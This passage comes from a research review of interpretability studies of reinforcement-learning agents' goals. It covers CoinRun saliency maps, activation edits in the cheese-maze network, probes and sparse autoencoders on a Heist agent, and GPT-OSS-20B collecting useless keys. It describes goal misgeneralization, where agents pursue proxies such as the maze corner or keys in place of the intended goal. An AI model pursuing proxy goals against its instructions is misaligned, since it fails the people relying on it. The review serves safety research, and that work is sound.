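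In the same game, enemies near the player looked more salient, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured salience against distance over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer and further away. They found that distance had almost no effect, so the pattern people had seen wasn't there.

Saliency maps sometimes show that an agent is relying on the wrong thing. A review, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes an experiment in which researchers added an on-screen hint that correlated with the best action. The agent played well, and saliency maps revealed that it relied on the hint. This was an easier problem than the coin because the researchers only needed to know whether the agent used the hint, not what it was trying to reach. The review also notes that saliency maps explain a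 decision from the current image alone and leave out causes such as the agent's plan or goal.

Other tests check whether a map is faithful to its network. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tests whether maps depend on what the network has learned and whether the pixels they highlight influence its decision. A map ought to pass both tests before anyone relies on it. But a faithful map of the CoinRun critic would also pass, even though it would show what affects the critic's value estimates, not what drives the policy's choice of actions.

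The most encouraging later result comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They defined an agent's "attention" to an object as the share of attribution that fell on it. They trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. In one, only the first ball earned reward. In another, the first ball counted as in normal Pong, and the agent also earned reward for bouncing the second off its paddle.

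Agents in the first version attended more to the first ball, and those in the second version attended more to the second. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could play either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball they attended to more, even after the balls had swapped colours.

In this case, attribution did predict what agents would pursue. But Pong makes this easier, because an agent has to track a ball to hit it, whereas a CoinRun agent can reach the coin without looking at it. The rewards also differed between the two versions, so someone who knew them could have guessed some of the preferences without a map. A harder test would use agents with identical training but different preferences, like those in the simplified Maze II, and check whether each agent's map predicts that agent's choices. Beylier and colleagues accept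 that attention alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they pair it with behavioural tests.

### The map or the inference

Most of the error in CoinRun came from inferring the agent's goal from the attribution map. Hilton and colleagues had good evidence that their features affected the network, and they did not predict that the agent would chase a coin placed somewhere else. Their map described the critic on ordinary levels. Inferring "the agent seeks coins" from "the coin raises the critic's estimate" requires two unsafe generalizations, one from the critic to the actor and one from levels where the coin is at the end to levels where it isn't.

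The second move would have been unsafe even if the critic had chosen the actions. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, and used this to explain why some attributions had the wrong sign. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The first two rows below show two ways they suggested the network could divide these 2 points. The third row adds another.

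| Points for coin and wall | Both visible | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics are equally accurate in training, so the reward can't determine which one the network learns. Attribution can in principle tell them apart because it examines the network's calculation, which gives it an advantage over methods that examine only behaviour. But it relies on the network having separate features for coins and walls, and training without moved coins does little to encourage that separation.

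The map was therefore partly misleading. "Coin" was probably too simple a name for a feature that also responded to speed and may have depended on a nearby wall. A more cautious label, such as "coin at the end of a level", would have made it less tempting to infer that the agent's goal was the coin.

Editing the agent's weights to blind it to coins would test the inference directly. The test would work better in levels with moved coins than in ordinary levels, where the coin is off the screen for most of the level and even a coin-seeker has to run right to find it. With moved coins, blinding a coin-seeker should cut its pickups to roughly the accidental rate, while an agent that only runs right should collect as many as before. Hilton and colleagues published their weights and editing method, so the experiment would take little effort to run.

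## Editing activations in the cheese maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues took a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes containing cheese, and changed its internal numbers while it ran. This is called an **activation edit**. The edits often made the mouse ignore the cheese, and sometimes sent it to an empty square. Nobody seems to have run a similar test in CoinRun by blinding an agent to coins.

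Mini and colleagues mainly studied a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. It was one of 15 networks, whose training regions ranged from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step.

In the 5×5 training, unlike in the original Maze I experiment, a mouse that goes to the corner and stops will often miss the cheese. This affects what the edits can show, as Alex Turner, who supervised the project, pointed out in a comment on the blog version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so it must have learned to detect cheese and steer towards it, at least at short range. Finding a cheese detector inside it was therefore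 expected. It was less clear how that detector would affect the network's behaviour when the cheese was far from the corner.

### What the mouse does where the paths part

The **decision square** is the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, if the cheese is off the route to the corner. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the mouse once in each. They discarded the mazes that had no decision square or had cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

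They tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances gave stable results:

| Distance | Accuracy using this distance alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
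| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together the three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help predict the outcome by itself.

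The mouse therefore favours cheese that is nearby and close to the corner, as it was in training. The blog post shows one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese, and another, with the cheese further from the corner, in which it doesn't make a two-square detour.

An agent that put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and discounted them for delay, would care only about the number of steps to each. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for steps, and concluded that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is mixed. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and dropping either one lowers the regression's accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, straight-line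 distance no longer improved the predictions of some regressions. The team also fitted the same regression to 13 of the networks, with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one, while larger values of the other two distances in the regression predicted less cheese-seeking in all 13.

When the team lengthened the path to the cheese in one maze and kept the straight-line distances the same, the policy itself became far less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square. The mouse's moves are partly random, so a longer path also gives it more chances to go wrong, but that doesn't explain the change in the policy at that square.

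The reference label "cheese" fits this network in 71.4% of the mazes where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The label "corner" fits in fewer than the remaining 28.6%, because the mouse sometimes goes to neither. In one maze it settles in a dead end well below the corner. The team first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later decided that the network's goals were richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right". A better label would be a rule that gives the probability of each destination in a given maze, and the regression is a rough version of that rule.

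This rule can be described in at least two ways that fit the network's choices at decision squares. One is that the network has several goals and the maze determines which one it pursues. Turner favours this view, known as shard theory, which holds that training produces several goals, each of which becomes stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. Another is that the network has one main goal, to reach cheese in the sort of place where cheese used to be, and goes to that place when it finds no such cheese.

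Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a maze network from Langosco and colleagues in mazes without cheese. In one maze, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%. That could have been a habit of going up, so they tried a maze where the path to the corner began with a move left, and the network gave that move a probability of 96%. The mouse was apparently drawn to the corner rather than simply going up, though this evidence comes from one maze.

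In another maze, a saliency map strongly highlighted the cheese, but the mouse walked away from it towards the top right. To test whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese, the researchers put the mouse there, with the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse had less than a 10% chance of moving left towards the cheese. As in CoinRun, a highlighted object was not necessarily a target.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

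Mini and colleagues worked with a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, which makes 32,768 numbers. They moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it. Channel 55 was one of the clearest.

A channel that follows the cheese might have no effect on the mouse, or might affect it by carrying other information, such as where the walls are. To test this, the team used resampling:

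1. Run the network on maze A as far as this layer.
2. Replace the values in the 11 channels with the values they had in maze B.
3. Let the network finish and choose a move in maze A.

If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if its own cheese had moved.

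Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. So the channels affect the mouse mostly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the positions matched. Even moving the real cheese would not change the best move in every maze, so the 40% does not measure the channels' share of the cheese's influence.

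When the swapped-in values came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse tended to go to the same spot in its own maze. It usually went to the top right instead if the values came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, much as it ignores real cheese in places like that.

A second test included a control, in which the team swapped 11 channels chosen at random from the rest. It covered 30 mazes and measured the average change in the move probabilities over every open square:

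| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the team had predicted, only the cheese channels had more effect when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place. But values from a maze with the cheese in the same place still had 70% as much effect as values from a random maze. The team admitted that they had expected a bigger difference. They suggested that they had picked channels with a large influence in general, and that averaging over all squares hides big changes at a few important ones. The second suggestion is convincing, since most corridors have only one sensible way to go. It is also a good reason to run the control at decision squares, but the team reported no such result.

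### Sending the mouse to an empty square

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, changing the channel by hand should redirect the mouse. The team changed one of 32,768 numbers, setting the channel's value to +5.5 at the position of the square they wanted the mouse to visit. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6, so the edit was roughly nine times stronger. They had tuned its size on one maze. The mouse often went to the region they had chosen and ignored the real cheese.

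To measure this, they calculated a normalized path probability. If the direct path from the start to a square takes t steps, and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_t, the measure is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

This is a kind of average probability per step, so it can be used to compare near and distant squares. A mouse that steps correctly with probability 0.9 each time has only a 12% chance of walking a 20-step path without a mistake, but the measure is 0.9 for a path of any length.

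In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one number in each to +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

These figures are not success rates, because if each step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a mistake only about once in 6,000 attempts. The averages also combine squares that are easy to reach with squares the mouse hardly ever reaches. After an edit, the measure was about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route. The mouse tends to follow this route anyway, so the edit explains little of the high figure. Comparison with the unedited network is a fairer test, and on average the edits raised the measure at every distance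 from the route.

In the comments on the blog post, Turner guessed that such edits would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

Because real cheese gave better results than the edit, Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found. This is likely, but the comparison may underestimate the influence of the 11 channels. Real cheese produces a natural pattern across the whole layer, whereas the edit puts one artificial number in each channel, so some of the shortfall may arise because the edit imitates the channels' natural activations poorly. Copying the channels' values from a maze with cheese on the target square would help to show how much of the shortfall this explains.

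### Two vectors that each work in only one direction

The team also tried an edit that required no search for particular channels. Write h(m, c, s) for all 32,768 numbers at this layer when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. The **cheese vector** is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is on its starting square:

v = h(m, c, start) − h(m, no cheese, start).

As the mouse moves through the maze, the program replaces the layer's numbers with

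h′(m, c, s) = h(m, c, s) + α·v,

where α is −1 to subtract the vector and +1 to add it. On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the numbers for a maze without cheese, so success there is guaranteed. On every other square it isn't, because the vector stays the same while the layer's numbers change with the mouse's position.

Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the drop. But adding the cheese vector had almost no effect.

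The team first guessed that the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese. In that case, adding it should have made the mouse keener to reach the cheese. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place. Adding the vector would then do little, since the network can already detect the cheese.

This explanation also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place. It did, and it often worked when the two cheese locations were up to about two squares apart. When they were farther apart, the vector usually had no effect. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In a third it did not, so the explanation is a good approximation but incomplete.

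A second vector affects the pull of the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when an open path leads all the way into the corner of the picture. Many mazes are smaller than the full grid and have solid wall around them, so they have no such path. Turner added one to a maze and took the difference:

u = h(maze with the added path, c, start) − h(original maze, c, start).

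(The main text of the paper prints this subtraction the other way round, but its appendix and Turner's post both give this order.)

Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in the maze where it used to settle in the dead end below. Subtracting the vector did almost nothing, and Turner did not know why.

The two puzzles may have the same answer. An edit seems to work when it changes whether the network detects something, and to fail when it repeats what is already the case:

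| Edit | Situation before the edit | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Cheese is there to remove | Ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Cheese is already there | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | The path into the corner is missing | Heads for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | The path is already missing | Almost none |

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it fits the edits to channel 55, which signalled cheese where there was none and attracted the mouse. If the explanation is right, adding a cheese vector to a maze without cheese should also draw the mouse to the empty square, and subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the corner's pull in a maze that already has the path.

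If the explanation is right, both vectors change what the network detects in the maze without changing what the mouse wants or how much it wants it.

One result from Turner suggests that the top-right vector also contains a position in the picture. A vector from a large maze worked well in some other mazes, but a vector from a very small maze attracted the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so the vector may have carried over the location of the small maze's top-right corner.

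Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks from Langosco and colleagues, and it worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese. The 1×1 network never did, so the vector had no cheese-seeking to suppress.

### A channel that pushes the mouse up

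The 11 cheese channels are in the middle of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, just before it chooses a move. This student project from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, begins with two mazes that differ by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other.

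Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. The student rotated both to get eight versions and summed the channel's values in each. The sum was about 36 in the two versions where the way to the cheese was up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

The next step was to look at decision squares where the sum was above 30, in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere:

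| When channel 121 is high | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The mouse's most likely move is up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

In the training region, a high value reliably meant that the cheese was up. Elsewhere it usually meant that the corner was up, and the mouse still moved up. Channel 73 worked similarly for moves to the right. When the cheese was outside the training region and the channel was high, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, though the cheese was to the right in only 33%.

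So the last layers apparently use the channel the same way in both kinds of maze, and the error happens earlier, when the network computes the channel's value. The student noted that the comparison is weakened because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the project did not control for this.

To check that the channel affected the mouse's movements, the student set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. In 15.7% of all the mazes, the edited network succeeded where the original had failed, and in 3.5% it failed where the original had succeeded, so chance does not plausibly explain the improvement.

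This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but weak evidence that removing it corrects the goal. The student chose these mazes because the mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right. Weakening an upward push would probably help almost any mouse there, but might well hurt one whose cheese was at the top left. A fair test of whether the goal had improved would put the cheese in all parts of the maze.

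The student also zeroed 16 of the most influential channels at once in the original maze. The move probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The student concluded that the information is spread over many channels, and that zeroing is a poor test for a channel whose values normally stay far from zero.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Channel 55 carries the position of the cheese, and channel 121 pushes the mouse in a direction. Somewhere between these channels, the network must combine the positions of the cheese and the corner with the layout of the walls in a way that favours one destination, but neither project found the part that does this.

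A reader of the blog post objected to its description of channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. The reader thought the channel was at least as likely to encode a belief about where the cheese was. That belief is the obvious thing to change when the cheese moves. Editing it could send the network to the wrong place without changing its goal.

Grietzer replied that different cheese channels seem to trigger different computations, each of which encourages pursuing cheese under slightly different conditions. The team had some evidence for this, since editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

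In reply, Turner defined "motivation" as whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a target that moves with the cheese. Under this definition, changing where the network represents the cheese as being counts as changing the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of steps that don't look like motivation, and that breaking one down into those steps will seem strange the first few times.

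The reader accepted this last point but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, whose plans might use the same belief in complicated ways. Turner agreed that it was not a practical way to control agents and was more interested in how the goals of trained networks are built.

Turner's definition is coherent, but it doesn't answer the objection, because knowing that a network has recorded where the cheese is doesn't show that it wants the cheese. Grietzer's reply is more promising because experiments could test it, though the evidence was preliminary. The results for the cheese vector favour the objection. Subtracting the vector has mostly the same effect as hiding the cheese, the vector transfers between mazes according to the cheese's position, and adding it does not increase cheese-seeking.

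Another commenter suggested subtracting a cheese vector at each layer in turn, which would be easy to do with the existing network. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture erases it. The commenter expected the same effect at later layers as long as the network was still identifying what the picture contained, so the layer where subtraction stopped working would be where planning began. But the vector is computed with the mouse at the starting square, so subtraction might also fail at any layer where the response to the cheese depends on the mouse's position, whether or not planning happens there.

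A cleaner test needs a mouse that uses the cheese's position for more than one purpose. Suppose researchers trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese brought a reward on a green background and a penalty on a red one, and an exit elsewhere always brought a small reward. They could then find the channels that tracked the cheese and edit them to indicate cheese at an empty square. If the channels carry a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse should go to that square on green and avoid it on red. If they carry a desire to go to that square, it should go there on both. Editing the mouse's desire for cheese would instead make it avoid cheese on green without changing how the network represents the cheese's position.

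The existing network was trained only to approach cheese, so it would make the same moves whether channel 55 represents a belief about where the cheese is or a desire to go there. The training confounds belief with desire much as it confounds the cheese with the corner. A maze with several targets, where an edit could change which one the mouse prefers, would also help separate the two.

Some networks do store something closer to an intention. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2026) studied a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and carries information from one step to the next. They found channels in which a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in a particular direction. Unlike channel 55, which records where an object is, these channels record what the agent is going to do. But they do not by themselves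 show why the agent will push the box.

### What the edits add to the behaviour

The behavioural statistics had already shown that the cheese attracts the mouse, that the mouse often goes to the top right instead, and that its choice depends on distance. Editing the activations confirmed that the position of the cheese matters, and also provided two pieces of information about the goal that watching the mouse could not.

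In CoinRun, it was unclear whether the agent ran past moved coins because it did not seek them or because it did not recognize them away from the wall. When the mouse ignores the cheese in the maze, the cause is usually what the network does with the cheese's position, not a failure to detect it. The cheese channels responded to cheese far outside the training region, and when the team wrote a strong cheese signal at a distant square, the mouse often ignored that as well. The conclusion depends partly on the team's visual inspection of the channels, and a count over many mazes would make it more secure.

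The influences of the cheese and the corner are also at least partly separate inside the network, since the team could weaken one and strengthen the other in the same run. The agent's behaviour alone is equally consistent with a single mechanism that scores every square in the maze. The separation gives some support to the idea that the network has several goals, though the two vectors may only change the input to a single mechanism.

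The edits do not show which destination the mouse will choose in a new maze. Someone who had found the 11 cheese channels but knew nothing about the mouse's behaviour would probably have predicted that it goes to the cheese, which is right in 71.4% of the mazes with a decision square. Predictions based on three distances measured on a picture of the maze are more accurate, at 82.4%, and neither project reported a prediction from the network's internals that exceeds this accuracy.

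Such a prediction would be a good test of whether researchers have found the network's preference. They could record the middle layer while the mouse is still on its starting square, use the recording to predict the choice at the decision square, and compare its accuracy with that of predictions from the three distances in mazes they had set aside. The recording has to come from well before the choice, because the last layer determines the next move and could predict it without revealing anything about a goal. The other 14 networks could provide a second test, since they range from one that never goes out of its way for cheese to some that nearly always find it. A method that reads goals from a network's internals should be able to rank them by how strongly they pursue cheese, without using data from their play.

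## Probes, sparse autoencoders and edits in a maze with keys

The mouse in the cheese maze had only one object to look for, whereas Heist, the Procgen game on which Keys and Chests is based, has up to four: a gem and three keys. The player's goal is the gem, which can be behind up to three coloured locks, and each lock opens only with the key of its colour. The blue key always comes first, then the green, then the red.

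In the 2026 post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a University of Cape Town student summarized their master's thesis on how an agent trained on Heist picks its next target. The student used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the cheese-maze network has, for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

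### An order that training enforces

In an ordinary Heist level, the locks force an agent whose only goal is the gem to fetch the blue, green and red keys in that order. An agent that had merely learned to visit the objects in the usual order would do the same. Although nobody designed Heist as a test of goals, its training levels therefore confound "reach the gem" with "follow the usual order".

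To separate the two, the student built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could now walk straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent choosing at random. Accidental pickups are unlikely because the blue key isn't on the way to anything else.

So "blue key", not "gem", is the correct label for where this agent goes first, but it doesn't explain why the agent goes there. During training, whenever a blue key was on the screen, a blue lock stood between the agent and the gem. The agent may value keys for themselves, as the one in Keys and Chests seemed to. It may follow the usual order out of habit. Or it may want the gem and treat every key it sees as necessary for getting it.

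All three explanations predict that the agent takes the blue key first in the cross maze, so distinguishing them would require other levels. One level could start the agent with a blue key and place a second one in an arm of the maze. An agent that values keys should fetch the second key, while agents that fit the other two explanations would have no reason to. Another level could leave out the gem, in which case only an agent that collects keys to get the gem should stop collecting them.

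### Reading the current target with a probe

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged. Write h for the list of numbers in a layer. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights w_k, and it gives the answer with the highest score

w_k · h,

which is each number times its weight, added up. A probe can do nothing more complicated than this. If it predicts well on new examples, the layer must contain the information in a form that is easy to use.

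The student trained probes to predict the direction of movement and the current target, which is the object the agent should collect next. In the table, "conv" stands for a convolutional layer and "fc" for one of the later layers, which combine information from the whole picture.

| Probe accuracy (%) | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
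| Direction of movement | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The student interprets this as two stages, in which the network first identifies the target and then works out how to reach it. The evidence for the second stage is weak, because the best direction score after the convolutional layers is less than four points above the best one within them. It is much clearer that the target becomes harder to decode towards the output. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a different kind of network, which had learned from records of agents moving around a grid. Probes could decode the agents' unstated subgoals from deep inside that network, but after long training they did worse close to its output. Someone who probed only the last layer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network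 did not represent a target.

The scores near 20% probably come from a problem in training the probes, not from missing information. In conv1a, the student found single channels that detect particular objects with more than 90% accuracy, including five for the blue key. A probe on the whole layer can use all of these channels, so it should beat chance easily. And fc3 produces the probabilities from which the program samples the agent's move, so it almost certainly contains information about the direction of that move.

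The probe's 99.3% score is also less informative than it looks, because the usual order of the keys confounds the agent's target with the contents of the screen. In an ordinary level, the remaining keys determine the current target. If there is a blue key, it is the target; if not, the target is the green key, and so on. A probe could score just as well on a network that detected the blue key but did not tend to fetch it.

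*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes two useful controls for probes on reinforcement-learning agents. The first corrects for lucky guessing. If a probe has accuracy acc, and always giving the most common answer has accuracy maj, its recovery is

(acc − maj) / (1 − maj).

For instance, if half of the correct answers in Heist were "up", 67.3% accuracy for direction would be a recovery of only about 35%. The second control tests the probe on random play, because an agent's habits can make its situation easy to predict.

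Random play wouldn't solve the problem in Heist, since the locks enforce the order on a random player too. The cross maze would be a better test of the probe because the agent did not take the blue key first in about 7% of runs there. If the probe still predicted the blue key in those runs, it would be decoding what is on the screen, whereas if it predicted the object that the agent went on to take, it would be decoding something closer to a choice.

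### Channels that serve every target

Mini and colleagues had found channels that followed the cheese. In Heist, the student expected to find similar channels for each object, and compared the network's responses to all four. The agent walked through a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step, the student swapped in each of the other objects and recorded the average value of each channel.

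In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every object, but at different strengths. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object was present, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The student concluded that the network identifies its target by how active a channel is, not by which channel is active.

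The correlations are weak support for this. The four versions of the picture differ only in one object, with the same walls and the agent in the same place, so averages over the whole picture would be correlated in almost any network. The differences in strength are more interesting, but they might reflect the objects' colours, since a blue key and a gem would produce different numbers even in a network that used neither.

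Alternatively, the network may have a separate code for each target but spread each code over many channels. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this might happen. A control network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of several quantities.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, small network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the layer's numbers h into a longer list of features z, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Write ĥ for the rebuilt numbers. Training makes

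|h − ĥ|² + λ · (sum of the features in z)

as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the layer. The second, whose strength is λ, pushes most of the features to zero at any one time. If the method works, each remaining feature stands for one thing, such as "the target is the green key".

The student trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 99.6% of the network's performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. But no feature corresponded to a single target. Setting one feature at one place in the maze could redirect the agent to different objects, depending on the value. The original channels had behaved the same way.

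The student took this as confirmation that the sharing is real and not a result of squeezing many features into few channels. That may be right, but the autoencoders could also have copied the layer instead of unmixing it. They had 128 features for a layer with 32 channels. Two features can copy a channel exactly, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, so 64 could copy the whole layer. Copying would produce nearly perfect reconstruction, and only a strong enough penalty on active features would prevent copying. Sparse autoencoders are not especially reliable detectors in any case. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which their features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at finding known information.

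The contrast with the cheese maze is also less clear because that maze had no second object, so nobody could tell whether channel 55 responded to cheese specifically or to whatever the mouse was seeking. The two networks also differ in depth. Training the smaller network in a maze with only cheese would help show whether the number of targets explains the difference.

### Adding a constant and clearing an arm

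If the strength of a layer's activity identifies the target, changing that strength should change the target. The student tested this with a crude edit, adding the same constant to every number in a layer while the agent was in the cross maze.

| Layer | Constant added | What the agent took first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
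| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv1a | Best value tried | Gem, 50% |

The agent still navigated the maze, although at the extremes it more often collected nothing. The student reported that this worked far better than adding vectors for particular objects, the method used in the cheese maze.

To explain why, the student followed single channels through whole episodes. In channel 18 of conv4a, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to do. Each time the agent collected an object, the values around that spot jumped to nearly zero. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive constant might therefore make the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

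This explains the green key but little else. If a larger constant means a later stage, then increasing it should send the agent to the green key, then the red key, then the gem. In conv4a, the agent went for the red key when the constant was negative, and it hardly ever went for the gem. The student was unsure why, suggested some kind of wraparound, and acknowledged that it is hard to know in advance which constant will lead to which object. The 94% shows that a crude edit can send the agent to the green key, but the constant was found by trying many values rather than predicted in advance.

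A second experiment gives better evidence. The student set the numbers in three arms of the cross to zero, leaving the fourth unchanged. The agent then went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked its way to the others. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect, but leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

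The result also suggests that the negative values mark places worth visiting. The student describes them this way, but also as suppressing objectives that the agent should leave for later. If they suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent to it, but the agent stayed away. A zero apparently means that there is nothing left to do in that part of the maze.

On this reading, the edit changes the network's representation of the maze but not its preferences, much like subtracting the cheese vector. The constant may work the same way. If it makes the network act as though the blue key is gone, the agent is still following its usual order when it goes for the green key, which comes after blue. Someone who saw only the 94% figure might think the edit had given the agent a new goal.

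The student warns that many of the edits push the network outside its normal range. Most of the successful edits to single channels and autoencoder features needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of those seen in ordinary play, so even a reliable edit may work by a route that the network never uses by itself. The student puts more weight on clearing the arms because the channels do take the value zero. Most of the results also come from one saved copy of one network, and the roles of individual channels drifted during training.

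*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which warns that probes can favour directions that a network does not itself use, includes a gentler kind of edit. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that supposedly encodes some fact, and a and b are a layer's numbers for two different inputs. The edit replaces a with

a + (v·b − v·a)·v,

which gives the first input the second one's natural value along that direction and leaves everything else alone. In the example there, a language model reads about a person born in the 1920s and receives the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model really uses the direction, its guess at the decade should move towards the 1980s.

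In Heist, researchers could make the same edit by taking the direction's value just after the agent collects the blue key and inserting it at the start of a level. This would avoid pushing the layer to strengths that it never reaches in ordinary play. If the agent then went for the green key, researchers would know that the direction encodes the stage of the game, but they still wouldn't know why the agent pursues the green key.

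### A useless key and a language model

Language models can also be drawn to keys they don't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with its internal representation of a grid, also tested the model on grids with keys. The model had to reach a goal square. When a locked door stood in the way, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

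In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. Unlike in Heist, they had not trained the model on these mazes, so they could only guess where the behavior came from.

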